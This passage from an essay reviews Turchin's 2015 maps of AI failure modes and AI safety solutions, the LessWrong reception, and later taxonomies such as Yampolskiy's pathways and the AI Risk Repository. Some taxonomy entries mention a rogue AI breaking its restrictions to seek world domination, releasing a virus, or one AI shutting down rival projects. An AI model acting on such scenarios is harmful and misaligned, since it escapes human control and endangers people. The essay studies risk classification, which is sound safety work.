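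### From one safe AI to all of them

Even a perfect version of this design would make only one AI safe. Turchin and colleagues made this problem their main subject in 2019 and classed most of the survey's proposals as local. The survey's closing table narrowly supports them. Of its 34 entries, 22 are designs for AI systems, and two of those, the AI Nanny and a community of AIs that police one another, are also meant to restrain other AIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already pointed out that it isn't enough for only some AIs to be safe, and said this was frequently forgotten. Turchin and colleagues added a classification of global solutions, based mainly on how many advanced AIs would exist.

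One group of solutions would prevent AI from being built at all, which would remove both its dangers and its benefits. Turchin and colleagues considered bans, sabotage and closing the world's chip factories, of which they counted about 200. They rejected the whole group because losing the benefits would be unethical and the pressure to build AI was too great. Closing the factories might not work anyway, since existing computers could be enough to build AI.

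One AI could also stop all the others. This would turn a local solution into a global one, but it might also start a war. If an American AI shut down a Chinese project, that might count as an act of war under international law, and a country that expected such a shutdown might attack first. An AI that did what its makers wanted could therefore still cause a catastrophe.

The AI Nanny is meant to be a gentler version, and Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of it. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The next two are a system with vast knowledge but limited reasoning, built by an international project, and a police force of narrow AIs. The highest is a superintelligence. Critics had objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost every AI safety problem first, and Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that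 its goals would be easier to define than those of a freer AI. The lower levels partly avoid this objection, but they still need somebody with the authority to watch the whole world, and Turchin and colleagues thought a Nanny might require a world government.

Many AIs might restrain one another. Together they would be more intelligent than any single rogue, and because their values would differ, a mistake in one AI's goals would matter less. But a rogue could still release a deadly virus before the others reacted. This solution also depends on the AIs having different weaknesses, just as multilayer protection does, and the research on similar mistakes suggests they may not.

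The last group puts humans inside the AI, through brain implants, emulated minds or organisations in which people and machines improve together. This removes the problem of aligning two separate parties, but the person at the centre may have bad values. The system could also give rise to a more powerful AI that no longer needs the humans in it.

In an earlier draft of *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger stated flatly that AI alignment is a local solution. In the published article, they are more hopeful that some local methods could spread. They favour emulated human minds of limited ability, organisations that improve themselves, and cheap "robotic brains" with built-in safety measures, which would give people less reason to build anything more dangerous. They also recommend selling AI safety as a service, as companies sell antivirus software,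 although a customer could use that service to make an AI serve selfish ends.

The remaining favoured solution is Comprehensive AI Services, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for many narrow but superintelligent tools with no goals of their own. The recommendations leave out an AI constitution but keep limits on self-improvement as part of the robotic brains. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge an objection to Drexler's tools from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that tools tend to become agents because agents are more efficient. Sotala and Yampolskiy had expected the same pressure to turn question-answering oracles into AIs that act for themselves.

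## How readers responded, and whether such maps are useful

LessWrong readers received the two AI maps mildly and said little about them. *A Map*, which Turchin had already shown at the Moscow meetup, got about 15 points (upvotes minus downvotes) and four comments. Turchin corrected his spelling of "alien" after a reader pointed out the mistake. Other comments added ways an advanced AI could stop working, such as a nearby supernova destroying its electronics. The solutions map got about 14 points and seven comments.

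A lack of interest in AI doesn't explain this. On 16 July, between the two posts, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's post about examples of AIs behaving badly received 41 points and 41 comments. Two days later Turchin announced that he had donated $10,000 to the Immortality Bus, a campaign bus promoting life extension. That post got 79 comments despite a final score of −2. A single example or decision is easier to argue with than an entry in a large diagram, because a reader who doubts the entry first has to work out why Turchin put it there.

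Some readers of the solutions map wanted more detail than its boxes gave. One asked for every box to link to a document describing its idea in more detail. Turchin replied that he had added some links to the file, that Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey contained many more, and that he would welcome help. Another reader wasn't sure what the AI Nanny entry meant, but guessed that there would be one Nanny, perhaps in many copies, and that all other AIs would have to give it access to verify that they were peaceful. The same reader wanted the map to separate the rules that bind the Nanny from those that bind everyone else. Anyone designing a Nanny would have to settle these questions, which a short label can't cover.

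### Fifty dollars for a new idea

The prevention roadmap got far more discussion, probably because of its cash prizes. Turchin (2015), in *Roadmap*, offered 50 dollars for each new way of preventing human extinction, up to 500 dollars in total. Each prize would go to the first person to post an idea that was missing from the diagram, rational and consistent with modern science. He called this "reverse crowdfunding" and paid for it with money he had earned selling art.

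Readers proposed better translation between languages, a more varied food supply, education about extinction risks from the age of five, a second moon, and a programme to breed geniuses. Turchin thought the breeding programme might work if humanity had 200 or 300 years, but that over decades it made more sense to find clever students and pay them. He also rejected prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, because he expected the public's odd ideas about extinction to dominate the prices. Other readers argued over whether such markets could provide useful information about very unlikely events.

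Turchin awarded prizes generously. The thread contains at least a dozen awards, including one for replacing the word "robust". The $150 payment recorded there covered only one reader's prizes, two they had won and a third that another reader had passed on to them. Turchin sent the money to the Against Malaria Foundation at that reader's request. Another reader won two prizes but asked him to cancel one after deciding that a world fluent in English might become a harmful monoculture.

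Turchin eventually wrote that he had spent twice his budget. He noticed that this gave him a conflict of interest, since he wanted every good idea for the map but had a reason to refuse them because he was paying. No reader mentioned another flaw in the rules, which offered a reward for adding an entry but none for showing that an existing one was wrong. The contest was therefore likely to make the map longer without making it more reliable.

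One reader said that Turchin had chosen a GNU licence without meeting its requirement to distribute a copy of the licence with the work. Another couldn't open the file without joining Scribd, a document-sharing site, so Turchin posted a direct link. A third wanted most entries to link to papers and advised him to drop the dates, because AI might arrive much sooner or later than the diagram showed. This reader also asked which risk "planetary mining" was supposed to reduce. Turchin answered that he had included it for people who think the main danger is running out of resources, but that he didn't believe space mining would be useful without nanotechnology.

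Turchin offered no prizes for his next map, the typology of extinction risks, because they might encourage people "to be too creative in thinking about new risks". He asked readers to send dangerous ideas privately or, if even a hint would be harmful, to say only that an idea existed. He had worried about this since 2008, when a geologist friend described a design for a probe that would melt its way deep into the Earth. Turchin thought somebody could use it for worldwide blackmail. He was most surprised by how easily he had learned of it, from someone who had nothing to do with extinction research. A complete list of dangers could also help someone who wants to cause one, a risk that is much smaller with a list of remedies.

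### Who used the maps

The failures map had its clearest influence within a few months, on Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which cites it in the abstract as earlier work on the undesirable behaviour an AI might show at different stages of development. Yampolskiy cites it five more times for particular dangers, including wars between AIs, an AI whose internal modules fight over different goals, and an AI that kills people to simplify its model of the world. He also thanks Turchin for comments on a draft, so the two were in contact before the paper was published.

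Unlike Turchin, Yampolskiy asks how an AI came to be dangerous. His table sets out eight pathways, with two rows for before and after deployment and four columns for deliberate acts, mistakes, the environment, and changes the AI makes to itself. He argues that deliberate malice is the most important problem, because someone who sets out to build a harmful AI can include every other kind of fault in it. He took individual dangers from Turchin but devised the structure himself.

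Kristen Carlson, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, used the lists more ambitiously in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019), treating taxonomies by Turchin, Yampolskiy and others as checklists. Carlson takes each pathway to disaster in turn and looks for measures that would block it or make it less likely, continuing until the measures cover most of the list. The paper proposes eleven measures, many of which rely on blockchain, a shared record that no single party can secretly alter.

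This is close to what Turchin hoped people would do with a map, but matching an entry on a checklist to a measure doesn't show that the measure would work. For several entries, including an AI that breaks its restrictions and fights for world domination, Carlson prescribes all eleven measures. The exercise is most informative where it fails, as with robots replacing humans. Carlson finds no guaranteed solution for this, since none of the measures stops machines from doing every job better.

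Later authors have mostly cited Turchin's articles. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, mention his work and Yampolskiy's as ways of categorising scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the 2018 article with Denkenberger among its references, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists a broader work that Turchin co-wrote with many others. Journal articles are easier to find and cite than a diagram on a personal website, so turning the failures map into an article probably did more to spread its ideas than any improvement to the diagram.

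The largest current survey, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), had collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents by March 2026, but none of the documents was Turchin's. This is weak evidence about the quality of his work. The team searched Scopus, a database of academic research, and several preprint servers, which would not normally turn up a forum post. They looked for documents whose title, abstract or keywords contained "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and Turchin and Denkenberger had called their article a "classification". However, the team also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, so they could have found the article in other ways.

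Turchin's work has an indirect connection to the database. Slattery and colleagues built one of their two classifications by revising Yampolskiy's taxonomy until it fitted their data. This classification sorts risks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether the harm is intended, and whether it comes before or after deployment. It does not use Turchin's main dimension, the AI's level of development, so he influenced the database very little by this route.

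### What a complete list can do

Turchin said he made exhaustive maps partly because people who have just learned about AI safety tend to improvise a solution or cling to a favourite, and a map shows them the alternatives. He said a map is also a quick way to check whether an idea is new, and that any systematic arrangement creates "free cells" that people can try to fill. In the roadmap thread he added that he wanted "to escape availability bias", which means giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. With an exhaustive list, readers still see the risks that nobody is talking about.

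The prize thread provides a small test of the second reason. One reader, who admitted posting twice without reading the whole roadmap, had looked up global catastrophic risks on Wikipedia, thought of solutions, and only then checked whether the map contained them. The first several weren't there. So the map worked for checking ideas, but this reader doubted that it was a good source of them, because several other people's suggestions stayed close to its existing entries.

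Another reader argued that a list of known plans can't cure availability bias, because most risks and plans have probably not been thought of yet. The reader preferred to start from general ways that systems fail, such as escalation or the overuse of a shared resource. Turchin replied that listing every known idea was his way of escaping the bias, though he agreed that a systems approach might produce a completely different map. His method does help with known ideas that one person would forget, but it doesn't address the reader's point about ideas nobody has had.

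There is better evidence that looking for gaps is useful. Slattery and colleagues divided AI risks into 24 types and found that the average framework covered only eight. Dangers that arise when many AIs interact appeared in 7 percent of frameworks. Turchin and Denkenberger's table already had a place for such dangers in 2018, so in this case an exhaustive scheme did include a neglected risk. But the database's gaps are easier to interpret than the table's empty cells, because the database shows how often other people discussed each type of risk.

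A list also depends on what its author chooses to sort. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) lists mostly causes, such as wrongly specified goals, poor coordination between developers, and coding errors. Wei Dai, who wrote the first version in a couple of hours, hoped that if none of the listed things happened, most of the existential risk from AI would be gone. Turchin commented that his own scheme differed by sorting an AI's external behaviour rather than its internal failures. His article with Denkenberger also sorts risks by cause, but only broadly.

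The difference matters for prevention. An AI might attack its rivals because somebody specified its goal badly, because its code contained an error, or because its owners were in a race and told it to. Each cause needs a different remedy, but a list of behaviours groups them together. But behaviour is what an outsider can observe, so Turchin's scheme would be more helpful for deciding what to watch for.

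One reader of Wei Dai's list objected that finding a separate solution for every item resembles overfitting, the mistake of fitting a statistical model so closely to known data that it predicts new data badly. The reader argued that a simple measure that deals with many entries at once is more likely to work against dangers nobody has listed. This objection applies to all such lists, and it is a good reason to distrust an item-by-item method like Carlson's. A list can still be useful for testing whether a simple measure is as general as people think.

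The ratings are a more serious weakness. When a reader of the extinction typology asked how Turchin had arrived at its probabilities, he answered that the numbers were "more or less arbitrary". He had chosen them to show that the risks were high and growing and added up to about 50 percent, roughly in line with other authors' estimates. No reader of the solutions map asked about its unexplained ratings. No one complained, either, that giving every idea an equal box makes remote ideas look as important as serious ones, though the planetary mining entry shows that this was a real problem. One sentence of argument per entry would at least have given readers some reasoning to dispute.

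Scott and Yampolskiy's *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) avoids part of this problem by starting from failures that have already happened. Having a real case behind each entry makes it easier to judge what went wrong and how to respond. But AI has never caused human extinction, so a list of past cases would leave out the events that Turchin cared about most. His subject requires speculative entries, so the lack of arguments for them matters more.

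Each diagram is also a separate file, so it can change or disappear while the post about it stays the same. The solutions map changed after July 2015. Turchin marked one round of changes to the roadmap in blue. Wei Dai's list was also hard to maintain, even though it was plain text. When a reader asked for reference links, Wei Dai added them where he could, and the page has nine dated additions up to August 2021. Kokotajlo had taken over the maintenance and imagined an encyclopaedic version, but later admitted that he had made only one or two edits. He suggested that the next step might be a gigantic Venn diagram.

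Slattery and colleagues handle references and updates much better than Turchin did. They record the page on which each risk appears and keep the original wording as far as possible. They review suggestions twice a year, log and date each version, and promise to say so on the website if they stop maintaining it. Between March and December 2025 they received 78 suggested documents and accepted nine. This takes ten authors, two universities and outside funding, whereas Turchin worked largely alone and paid contributors with his own money.

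Even this database has no estimates of how likely or severe each risk is. A risk that appears in fifty documents may be more likely than one that appears in two, or just easier to write about. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research to fill it.
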